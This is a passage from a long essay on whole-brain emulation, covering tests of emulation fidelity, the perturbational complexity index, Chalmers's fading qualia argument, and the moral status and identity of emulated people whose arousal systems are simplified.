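Zanichelli and colleagues report that the emulation field has no standard way to evaluate its models, and they want tests of embodied behaviour and of responses to controlled disturbances. Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on mind uploading, sketch a set of tests for a human emulation in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025). They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person. They would measure firing rates, the intervals between spikes and the correlations between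 neurons, as well as memory, planning, language, motor skill and the recall of personal events. The emulation should match the person's abilities rather than exceed them, so if the person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too.

They didn't design the battery for the arousal system, but it is easy to adapt. The last column below is inference.

| Test | What the builder does | Where simpler levels would probably fall short |
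|---|---|---|
| Brief disturbance | Excites a patch of simulated cortex and measures how complex the response is | Perhaps nowhere, if the settings suit waking |
| Sleep and waking | Keeps the emulation up all night, then lets it rest | Level 1 never sleeps; levels 2 and 3 keep to their timetable however long the night was |
| Drugs | Simulates a drug that acts on the cortex and another that acts on the locus coeruleus | Levels 1 to 4 have no cells for the second drug to act on |
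| Learning | Stages a near miss with a car on an ordinary day and asks about the day a week later | Levels 1 to 3 remember the near miss no better than the rest |
| Emotion | Leaves the emulation alone and hungry in a simulated flat with a kitchen | At levels 1 to 3, hunger doesn't strengthen the urge to cook |
| Reports | Switches levels in the middle of a conversation and asks whether anything has changed | Unknown |

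The drug test separates the levels well. Pharmacologists think the sedative dexmedetomidine works largely by reducing activity in the locus coeruleus. At level 5, the builder can simulate the drug at its receptors and see whether the emulation becomes drowsy. At level 4, the builder can add a term for the drug to the formula, but must decide beforehand how drowsy it should make the emulation.

Drugs that act on the cortex are easier to imitate with a few settings. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) simulated propofol much as Krishnan's group had, by lengthening the decay of inhibitory currents from 5 to 7 milliseconds, and their simulated brain then produced slow waves. But in the whole-brain runs they also raised spike-frequency adaptation from 5 to 30 picoamps, so they too changed something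 the arousal system normally sets.

Linssen and Koene advise testing people immediately after uploading, because becoming an emulation could itself change someone's goals and personality and so confound the comparison with the original. This advice conflicts with the learning test, which takes at least a week. The conflict matters less when the builder compares copies with one another, because every copy goes through the same transition.

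Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. There is no agreement on which tests to include or which scores are good enough, and the choice depends partly on social norms and on which sources people trust. They also take it as an axiom that whole-brain emulation will work, and set aside the debate about whether an emulation would be conscious. A perfect score would therefore show that the copy does what the original did, but inferring what the copy feels would also require a theory of consciousness.

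### The perturbational complexity index

One test for the battery aims at consciousness more directly. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, developed the perturbational complexity index for patients who can't respond. The calculation has four steps:

1. Excite the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the EEG over the next 300 milliseconds. Repeat this many times and average the results.
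2. Estimate from the EEG which places on the cortex responded, and when. Write a 1 for each place and moment with a significant response and a 0 for all the others.
3. Compress this grid of ones and zeros by counting how many different patterns it takes to rebuild it.
4. Divide by roughly the count that a random grid with the same share of ones would give.

The index is c × log₂L / (L × H), where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy, which is 1 when half the entries are ones and smaller otherwise. If a grid has 1,000 entries, half of them ones, then log₂L is about 10, so 50 patterns give an index of about 0.5 and 20 patterns give about 0.2.

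The index is low if the response stays in one place, and also if the whole cortex responds in the same way. In one sleeping volunteer, a weak pulse caused a short, local response, with an index of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a slow wave across the cortex, but the index was only 0.23. When the volunteer was awake, the weak pulse gave an index of 0.51.

| State | Index |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
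| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia with midazolam, propofol or xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Lighter propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking (one person) | 0.46 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

Before using the index on unresponsive patients, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) tested it on 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could say whether they had been conscious (*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*). The usual cut-off is 0.31, which best separated consciousness from unconsciousness in a benchmark population of this kind, according to *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*. The index also stays high under the anaesthetic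 ketamine, when people don't respond but can have vivid hallucinations (*Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness*). Together with the result in REM sleep, this is the best reason to think that the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness.

Sacha and colleagues have already run the test on a simulated brain with 68 regions, each modeled as an averaged population of neurons. They raised the firing of one region in the right frontal lobe for 50 milliseconds. With adaptation at 5 picoamps, a wake-like setting, the response spread widely and lasted. With adaptation at 120 picoamps, as in deep sleep, it stayed near the stimulated region and soon died out. Across 60 runs at each setting, the wake-like one gave clearly higher values on the test. A level 1 emulation would probably pass this test as well, since changing one fixed number was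 enough to change the result here.

But few people would think that a simulation of 68 averaged brain regions is conscious, and nobody has been able to check the index against reports in a simulation, as researchers have in people. A high value is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is conscious. The index also draws heavily on integrated information theory, as *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* explains, and that theory's current proponents deny that an emulation on a conventional computer could be conscious.

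A low value would be more useful. If the level 5 copies scored about 0.5 and the level 1 copies about 0.2, the simpler settings would have put the cortex into something like deep sleep, regardless of what the emulation reported. The index can't measure affect, though, because its calculation doesn't depend on whether an experience is pleasant or painful. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* concludes that even in people, no established method can objectively measure the state of consciousness.

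### Asking the emulation

The obvious test of feeling is to ask the emulation, but its answer would come from the simulated cortex, which learned to talk about pain over decades in which the arousal system still worked. If those speech habits are intact, the emulation might keep saying "that hurts" after whatever made the pain matter is gone.

Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of words produced without their usual causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation's words are much better evidence because they come from a copy of the processes that produced the original person's words, although at level 1 some of those processes are missing.

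The builder can make habit a less likely explanation for a copy's answers by testing its choices as well as its words. Suppose the emulated person has one hand in simulated icy water and can take it out at any time by giving up part of an evening with a friend. If a level 1 copy says that the cold is agony but never gives up a minute to escape it, its words are probably habit. If it gives up more time as the water gets colder, as the level 5 copies do, then the pain still affects its decisions. This doesn't prove that the copy feels the pain, but it shows that more than the vocabulary has survived.

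A complaint is stronger evidence of a loss than silence is of preservation. Someone whose settings change in mid-conversation might say that the room looks the same but nothing in it seems to matter. Old habits are unlikely to produce such a remark, since the original person may never have said anything like it. A person who notices nothing could still have lost something, just as some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see (Anton syndrome).

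### The fading qualia argument

David Chalmers has argued for giving more weight to the absence of any reported change after a replacement. His paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how these states depend on one another and on outside inputs. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

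The argument starts by supposing that the principle is false:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a conscious person has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Then replace a second neuron, and so on until only chips remain. The organisation stays the same throughout.
3. The series begins with a conscious person and ends with an unconscious copy. Somewhere along it, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
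4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No other known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, consider Joe, who is halfway along. He is at a basketball game, where he sees pale pink but says, and on a functional account also believes, that the shirts are bright red. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
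6. It is very implausible that a conscious being like Joe could be so wrong. So experience probably doesn't fade, and the silicon copy is conscious after all.

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. He responds to the case of Anton syndrome by arguing that the patients' ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe's works perfectly.

For the arousal system, the argument clearly applies to level 5, as long as the simulated cells respond as the real ones did. A builder could then replace the cells of the locus coeruleus one at a time without changing the organisation at any step. The argument also counts against the view that feeling needs living cells.

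Chalmers's principle doesn't by itself cover levels 1 to 4, because replacing 50,000 cells with one fixed number changes how the whole brain responds to events. If someone's feelings fade as a builder moves from level 5 to level 1, that person needn't be like Joe, because their behaviour changes too. They stop jumping at loud noises, and they may say that they care less. Chalmers mentions a similar, harmless kind of fading in drowsy people, whose experience dims but whose functioning also changes, and who don't believe that they are wide awake.

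### Might a coarser copy be enough?

The argument can be extended to level 4. Chalmers requires a description just detailed enough to determine everything the system would do in any situation. He thinks the level of neurons probably suffices, "although a coarser level might also work". Mogensen (2025) also notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that replacing pieces larger than single neurons might preserve all of a system's capacities. If a formula sent the forebrain the same signals as the real nuclei in every situation, then the nuclei's inner workings would be finer detail than Chalmers requires.

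The battery can help to show whether any formula does so. If the level 4 copies differ from level 5 in what they learn or how they react to drugs, the formula has left something out and the argument doesn't apply to it. If a thorough search finds no difference, there is some reason to think the argument does apply. This seems to me the most useful thing the behavioural tests could establish.

In his second thought experiment, Chalmers imagines a switch that passes control back and forth between a piece of brain and a chip that does the same job. If the two produced different experiences, a person's view of an apple could flip between red and blue without the person noticing. Chalmers thinks this is absurd, and that running the experiment would be pointless because the person is bound to report no change. But nobody knows beforehand whether an emulation would report a change when switched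 between simulated nuclei and a simple setting that replaces them, so that experiment is worth running.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find Chalmers's result absurd. He considers a switch that leaves the signals from the back of the brain to the front exactly the same, and argues that it would not be surprising if introspection missed a real change in experience. A perfect formula for the arousal nuclei would put the cortex in much the same position. Chalmers also seems to have lost some confidence in the switching argument. He thought it was the stronger argument in 1995, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading qualia argument.

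### Does the argument assume functionalism?

Functionalism is the view that what a system does, not what it is made of, determines its experiences. In the fading qualia argument, Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with Joe's thinking, because Joe works exactly as a normal person does. Critics, including Ned Block in Mogensen's account, object that this assumes part of what the argument sets out to prove. If experience depends on biology, Joe's introspection is badly wrong, and a purely functional description would never reveal the error.

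I think the objection is partly right. The argument doesn't assume that function determines experience, but it does assume that function determines whether someone's judgement is sound, and a person who rejects functionalism has little reason to accept that. Still, Joe's situation is very strange, and Mogensen expects someone may find a way to repair the argument.

Mogensen has a different objection. If a bronze statue is replaced with gold one tiny piece at a time, at some stage it is unclear whether it is still a bronze statue, though it is never a faintly bronze one. Similarly, if consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, then halfway along Chalmers's series it may be unclear whether there is a brain, and so unclear whether Joe has an experience. He never has a faded, pale pink experience, so he is never wrong in the way that Chalmers describes. This objection works only if experience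 depends on the activity of the brain as a whole. Otherwise, replacing only the visual neurons could leave Joe blind without his noticing, while he still heard the crowd normally.

If Mogensen's biological alternative is true, the arousal system does not matter for this question. An emulation has no living cells at any level, so level 5 would be no more conscious than level 1.

### What the results would mean

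The comparison could still favour one side of the debate over whether the nuclei enable feeling or are part of it.

| Result | Which view it favours | How the other side could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 copies fear, avoid and complain as level 5 copies do | Enabling, and against Solms, who expects no feeling with preset precision | The cortex is acting out of habit |
| Level 4 copies match level 5, but level 1 to 3 copies say that nothing matters to them, though their index stays high | Constitutive, in Solms's version, where feeling is the adjusting of precision | The cortex generates the feeling but no longer gets the signals it needs |
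| Level 5 copies report feelings that even the best level 4 copies lack | Constitutive, with the cells themselves playing a part | The formula left out a signal, such as a peptide |

The first result would be the most informative, because it would contradict a definite prediction. Solms expects the second, but someone who holds the enabling view could expect it too. After the third, the builder would have to look for the missing signal. If the builder found it and the difference disappeared, the enabling view would gain some support.

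Some disagreements would continue whatever the tests showed. One is whether feeling remains when a playback of recorded signals replaces the nuclei, since the emulation would say the same things either way. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle this either, because a recording wouldn't respond if events went differently, so the organisation isn't the same. Behavioural tests also can't show whether a conventional computer can be conscious at all. Farisco and colleagues make a more general point, taken from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that even a perfect match between brain states and experiences would be compatible with several theories of how the two are related, including dualism.

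It is just as hard to settle whether there is feeling that nobody reports. Suppose a builder emulates the periaqueductal grey along with the forebrain, but cuts the fibres that run up from the periaqueductal grey and leaves those that run down. When something injures the emulated person, her body might cry out and pull away while she says she feels fine. Merker could say there is pain in the midbrain that she can't report. LeDoux and Brown would call the cry a reflex. Asking her wouldn't help, because her answers come from a cortex that no longer receives signals from the periaqueductal grey.

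## How should such an emulation be treated, and would it be the same person?

Even after thorough testing, a builder may not know whether an emulated person feels anything, but still has to decide whether it is acceptable to experiment on her, switch her off or delete her. The answer depends partly on whether replacing the arousal system removed her consciousness, left her conscious but without affect, distorted her affect or preserved everything. It also depends on what gives a being moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions, as most people think a dog does and a cup does not.

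If the replacement preserved everything, Nadia, the emulated woman who stubbed her toe, would have the same moral status as any other person, and people would owe an emulated mouse whatever they owe a living one. Linssen and Koene accept that someone like Nadia might have a claim to human rights.

### No consciousness

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that acts like a person but experiences nothing. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, and he would save the human. He is less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would save the zombies, partly because he might be wrong about them. He thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens makes it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

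Chalmers also allows that intelligence or agency might give a being some moral status without consciousness. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, discusses the view that agency alone is enough, which would give even a robot vacuum cleaner some status. He finds this view hard to defend because, unless the interests of sentient beings always come first, the interests of enough vacuum cleaners would outweigh a grave interest of an animal.

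According to integrated information theory, no emulation on a conventional computer is conscious, whatever its arousal system. But a builder would have to be extremely confident in that theory to treat an emulated person as an object whose interests don't matter. By Chalmers's reasoning, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that emulated people matter as much as other people, a thousand of them should get about as much moral weight as one human.

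### Consciousness without affect

Chalmers uses a "philosophical Vulcan" to ask whether feelings are necessary for moral status. Unlike the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who control their emotions, a philosophical Vulcan has none. It perceives, thinks and pursues goals such as advancing science, but nothing feels good or bad to it. Chalmers would not choose to become one, but he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and that killing one is roughly as bad as killing a human.

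Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as everyone else and Vulcans don't matter at all, a tiny difference in feeling makes an enormous moral difference. If they matter less, then so do real people with a narrow emotional range, which he also finds monstrous. Someone who thinks moral status requires affect could accept the sudden jump at zero, because a being that can't feel anything good or bad arguably can't be better or worse off.

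In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, the philosopher Declan Smithies argues that Vulcans have no moral status. He points out that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, and that rainforests matter only because of their effects on other beings. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else.

Smithies also describes the Blob, a creature that sees red things and thinks "That is red", but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. He argues that nothing could make its life go better or worse, citing the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must connect with something they could find attractive. On Smithies's account, a desire gives someone a reason to act only if it disposes them to feel pleasure or displeasure, so the Vulcan's scientific goals give it no reason to act.

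Chalmers answers that wanting and liking are separate in the brain, so a Vulcan can be motivated without feeling pleasure. A Vulcan also judges its goals to be important, and he thinks this judgement is a reason to act. He is less sure about creatures that have only simple sensations.

Birch takes a position between the two. He thinks a being has moral status if its experience registers whether its interests are succeeding or failing, usually through pleasure and pain but also through consciously endorsing goals. A Vulcan, which feels neither pleasure nor pain, can therefore have moral status, but an animal that experiences only something like white noise doesn't.

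An emulation with fixed settings might not resemble Chalmers's Vulcan, because a flat dopamine signal could also weaken its wanting. If Nadia still got up every morning because she thought her work important, Birch would grant her moral status. If she lay in bed, indifferent to everything, she would be closer to the Blob. But the woman who recovered from akinetic mutism reported that nothing had mattered to her, and nobody would say she had lost her moral status while ill.

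One explanation is that she kept the capacity to care, which illness had blocked. Smithies also appeals to capacity, holding that a being has moral status if it is capable of pleasure or displeasure. Nadia's forebrain comes from someone who had feelings for decades. If a better substitute for the arousal system would bring her feelings back, she arguably still has the capacity for them, and so has moral status even on Smithies's view. Opponents could reply that she doesn't yet have a capacity if she needs new parts to exercise it. Still, installing those parts seems more like treating a patient than creating a new being.

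*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post responding to Chalmers, argues that even if a Vulcan's life contains nothing good or bad, this might itself be bad for the Vulcan compared with the life it could have. If so, there would be strong moral reasons to give it feelings. If replacing the arousal system removed Nadia's affect, her builder should therefore treat the loss as an injury to repair, not as permission to use her as a tool.

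Chalmers warns that if people decide that only feeling matters, they may build AI systems without affect to avoid harming them, and then treat those systems as tools. Fixed arousal settings might make it easy for the builder of an emulation to do the same.

### Distorted affect

Chalmers, Smithies and Birch agree that a being that can suffer has moral status. An emulation with distorted affect could suffer more than the person it was copied from ever did, because someone else controls its settings and can keep it in a state that no living brain would stay in for long.

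At replacement level 1 the emulation never sleeps. If the model includes the chemical changes that build up in the cortex during waking, Nadia might be exhausted but unable to fall asleep. If it doesn't, she might never feel tired, but she would still have no break from being awake.

In a living brain, alarm normally fades, partly because locus coeruleus cells limit their own release of noradrenaline and partly because the cortex recognises that the danger has passed. A fixed high noradrenaline setting removes both limits. Nadia might know that she was safe and still feel on edge, and nothing she thought or did could lower the setting. Her distress may be milder than this implies, since the experiment with propranolol and the accident story suggests that noradrenaline isn't the main source of the feeling, but nobody has tested a high setting that never changes.

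Speeding up an emulation could make any such mistake worse. Birch mentions Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people could run emulated brains faster. If Nadia runs a hundred times faster than real time and an operator leaves the wrong setting on over a weekend, for about 60 hours, she experiences about 250 days of it.

**Artificially content.** An operator might instead try to keep her happy. Raising dopamine would be a poor way to do it, since it might make her want things more without enjoying them. If some parameter did make her content, turning it up would be a kindness on the view that only pleasure matters. Chalmers and Smithies both reject that view, because two people with the same experiences can differ in how well their lives are going, for example if one of them is deceived.

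If Nadia's employer controls how content she is, her saying she is happy to work all night is very weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her. Birch similarly argues that people should discount any sign of sentience that an AI system or its designer may have learned to fake.

Giving Nadia control of her own settings would avoid some of these problems but create another. Panksepp's animals worked to switch on electric currents in their brains, and a person who could raise her own pleasure with a thought might do little else. As a compromise, she could have the right to refuse any change, the settings could have fixed upper and lower limits, and an outside body could inspect a record of every adjustment.

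Outside control also has benefits. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap with Bostrom, has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. That could spare an emulated laboratory mouse a lot of pain. Leaving the pain systems out of an emulated person would need more justification, because it would bring her closer to being a Vulcan, a conscious being with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

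### Precaution

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy. As BioEdge reports it, the principle is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. On his blog, aleph.se, Sandberg says he is agnostic about whether a being needs experience to have any moral status.

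The principle works best when the emulation closely resembles its original. A simplified arousal system makes the principle less reliable because a mouse whose noradrenaline is stuck at a high level is not in the state of an ordinary mouse. A living mouse with the same alteration would be a better comparison. An operator who followed only the simple version of the principle might keep the emulated mouse in a comfortable cage and think nothing was wrong.

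Birch's more detailed framework defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. He thinks people should then take precautions in proportion to those risks, with panels of informed citizens helping to decide what is proportionate.

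One of his proposals concerns neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Under what he calls the brainstem rule, an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it gains a working brainstem that regulates its arousal and sleep-wake cycle. An artificial equivalent would also count if it performed the brainstem's main functions, including registering the body's needs and selecting the most urgent. A level 4 emulation with a simulated body could meet this condition, but a level 1 emulation would not, because it has no sleep and its settings don't respond to its needs.

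But a builder couldn't avoid precautions by choosing level 1, because the brainstem rule is only one way to become a sentience candidate. Birch also thinks an emulated animal brain is a candidate if it shows the same pattern of behaviour that made the living animal one. By that standard, a level 1 emulation that winced, avoided injury and complained would probably count.

Birch uses the case of Kate Bainbridge to show the harm that can result from assuming a patient is unconscious. She fell ill at 26 with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers, thinking she was unconscious, never explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she said she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of having her airway suctioned. Birch proposes treating any sign of pain in such patients as real, whatever the diagnosis, and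 the same policy would suit an emulation.

### Can memories survive without the person?

Even a well-treated emulation might not be the same person as the original. Meier examines how the arousal system relates to personal identity by criticising Lockean accounts, which derive from John Locke's. On the modern versions, a person continues to exist as long as enough of her memories, beliefs, intentions and other mental states carry on in overlapping chains. For example, a woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten.

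Meier's counterexample to the Lockean view is a patient with damage only to the arousal system. A lesion there no bigger than a sugar cube can leave someone in an irreversible coma. If her cortex still has a blood supply, the physical basis of her memories survives, so a Lockean has to say that she still exists. Meier finds this unacceptable for a theory that defines people by their minds, because the patient will never have another experience.

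1. *Memories that can't become conscious are not mental states.* Meier replies that almost all of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any moment, and that in dreamless sleep all of them are. If Lockeans don't want people to stop existing every night, they have to count stored beliefs. A Lockean might insist that stored beliefs count only if the sleeper later wakes. Meier answers with a story about two brothers who go to bed at midnight. Thanatos dies of a heart attack at once, while Hypnos falls into a dreamless sleep and dies at dawn. Both had their last experience at midnight, but Hypnos surely existed until dawn.

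2. *Losing the arousal system changes the stored states themselves.* The psychologist Hans Eysenck thought that extraverts have lower cortical arousal than introverts, so a patient without arousal might have a different personality. Meier replies that the theory is controversial and that personality is only one kind of mental state. Someone's belief that London is the capital of the United Kingdom doesn't change when she is drowsy.

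3. *Doctors might one day replace the arousal system.* In that case the coma would not be truly irreversible. Meier doubts that a working prosthesis will ever exist, and he also doubts that whoever woke with one would be the same subject. The person might need the very network that developed along with the rest of her brain. He admits that nobody knows, but takes the complexity of the system as a possible sign that this is so.

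Meier recommends adding a condition to Lockean accounts, that a person's mental states must remain accessible to consciousness. This seems reasonable, but it also reveals a gap in the story of the brothers, because Hypnos could have woken at any time before dawn and the patient can't. The story shows that a person can exist without ever waking again, but it doesn't show that she can exist without the ability to wake. A Lockean could therefore accept Meier's condition and say it was implicit all along.

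### Is the emulation the same person?

Meier's doubt about a prosthesis is much weaker when applied to an emulation. His patient would keep her own cortex and receive an artificial arousal system, but an emulation's cortex is artificial too. If a person can't survive replacing the cells that wake her, it is hard to see how she could survive replacing the cells that store her memories. Anyone who accepts that an emulation can be the original person already accepts that she doesn't need her original cells, and has no reason to make an exception for the locus coeruleus.

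The replacement can still matter if it changes how she works. Meier's reply to the second objection suits a patient in a coma, whose beliefs stay as they are, but a running emulation keeps learning. Fixed settings distort that learning, which could leave the emulation with little of the original's character after a few years. On a Lockean account it could still be the same person, because people also survive gradual changes of character, such as those after brain injury. The change would harm her, as an illness that altered her character would, but it would not necessarily end her existence.

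Meier assumes that the arousal system controls only wakefulness and doesn't influence what someone is aware of. The outcome could be different if theories like Solms's are right that brainstem activity is itself felt, because replacing it would then remove part of the conscious subject and not just the means of waking her. Even then, a Lockean who judges survival only by memories and beliefs, not by who is feeling, would say that the person had survived.

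Under Meier's accessibility condition, whether a person survives in an emulation that is not running depends, strangely, on whether someone could still wake it. Suppose a builder scans Nadia's whole brain but has no substitute arousal system that can wake her. Her stored cortex is like the comatose patient's, except that someone might later add one that works. If the builder throws away the scan of her brainstem and nobody can replace the lost information, her memories might survive in the file even though she no longer exists.

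According to Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg also raises the question of identity for copies that run in parallel. If a builder starts twenty copies at level 5 and twenty at level 1, all forty are connected to the original by the same memories. They can't all be numerically the same person as her, because they are distinct from one another. Counting only the level 5 copies as her wouldn't solve the problem, since there are twenty of those.

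### What a cautious builder would do

A cautious builder has little to gain by leaving out the nuclei. Omitting the noradrenaline and serotonin cells from a thousand emulated people would save only about a third of one per cent of the memory that one more person needs. The possible harm is much greater: if there is a 5 per cent chance that fixed settings destroy or distort affect, the expected number of people harmed is 50. Because all thousand share the same design, the more likely outcome is that either none or all of them are harmed, so adding more people doesn't spread the risk.

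This doesn't mean that the builder should install simulated nuclei immediately. The necessary data are missing, and a closed loop based on guesses could create its own dangers. If alarm excites the cortex and the excited cortex increases alarm, a slightly wrong connection could send the emulation into a panic that fixed moderate settings would never produce. A reasonable first version might use a level 4 formula with a simulated body, strict limits on how high each signal can go, and a way for the person to ask for sleep or a pause.

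The builder should also scan and keep the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain, even if the first version doesn't use them. Storing this data costs little compared with storing data for the rest of the brain, and it lets someone repair the emulation later.

Tests on copies need similar care, because they may create the suffering they are meant to detect. Running twenty copies with high noradrenaline might create twenty frightened people. The builder could start with short runs at moderate settings, using the copies most likely to resemble the original, and store the copies afterwards instead of deleting them. The original person should decide before the scan whether she accepts such tests, and whether she would rather run with a crude arousal system or wait in storage, probably without experiencing anything, until a better one is available.

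Some precautions shouldn't depend on the builder's goodwill. Birch proposes requiring a licence for any company whose work carries even a small risk of creating an artificial sentience candidate, with a code of practice that requires openness. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality, and worry that only wealthy people will afford the best. They recommend a minimum set of standard tests.

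Receptors can take far more memory to model than the nuclei, so companies selling cheap emulations would be most tempted to simplify the receptors. The minimum tests should include some that can detect a loss of feeling or wanting, because a cheap emulation could lose both and still do well on memory and conversation.
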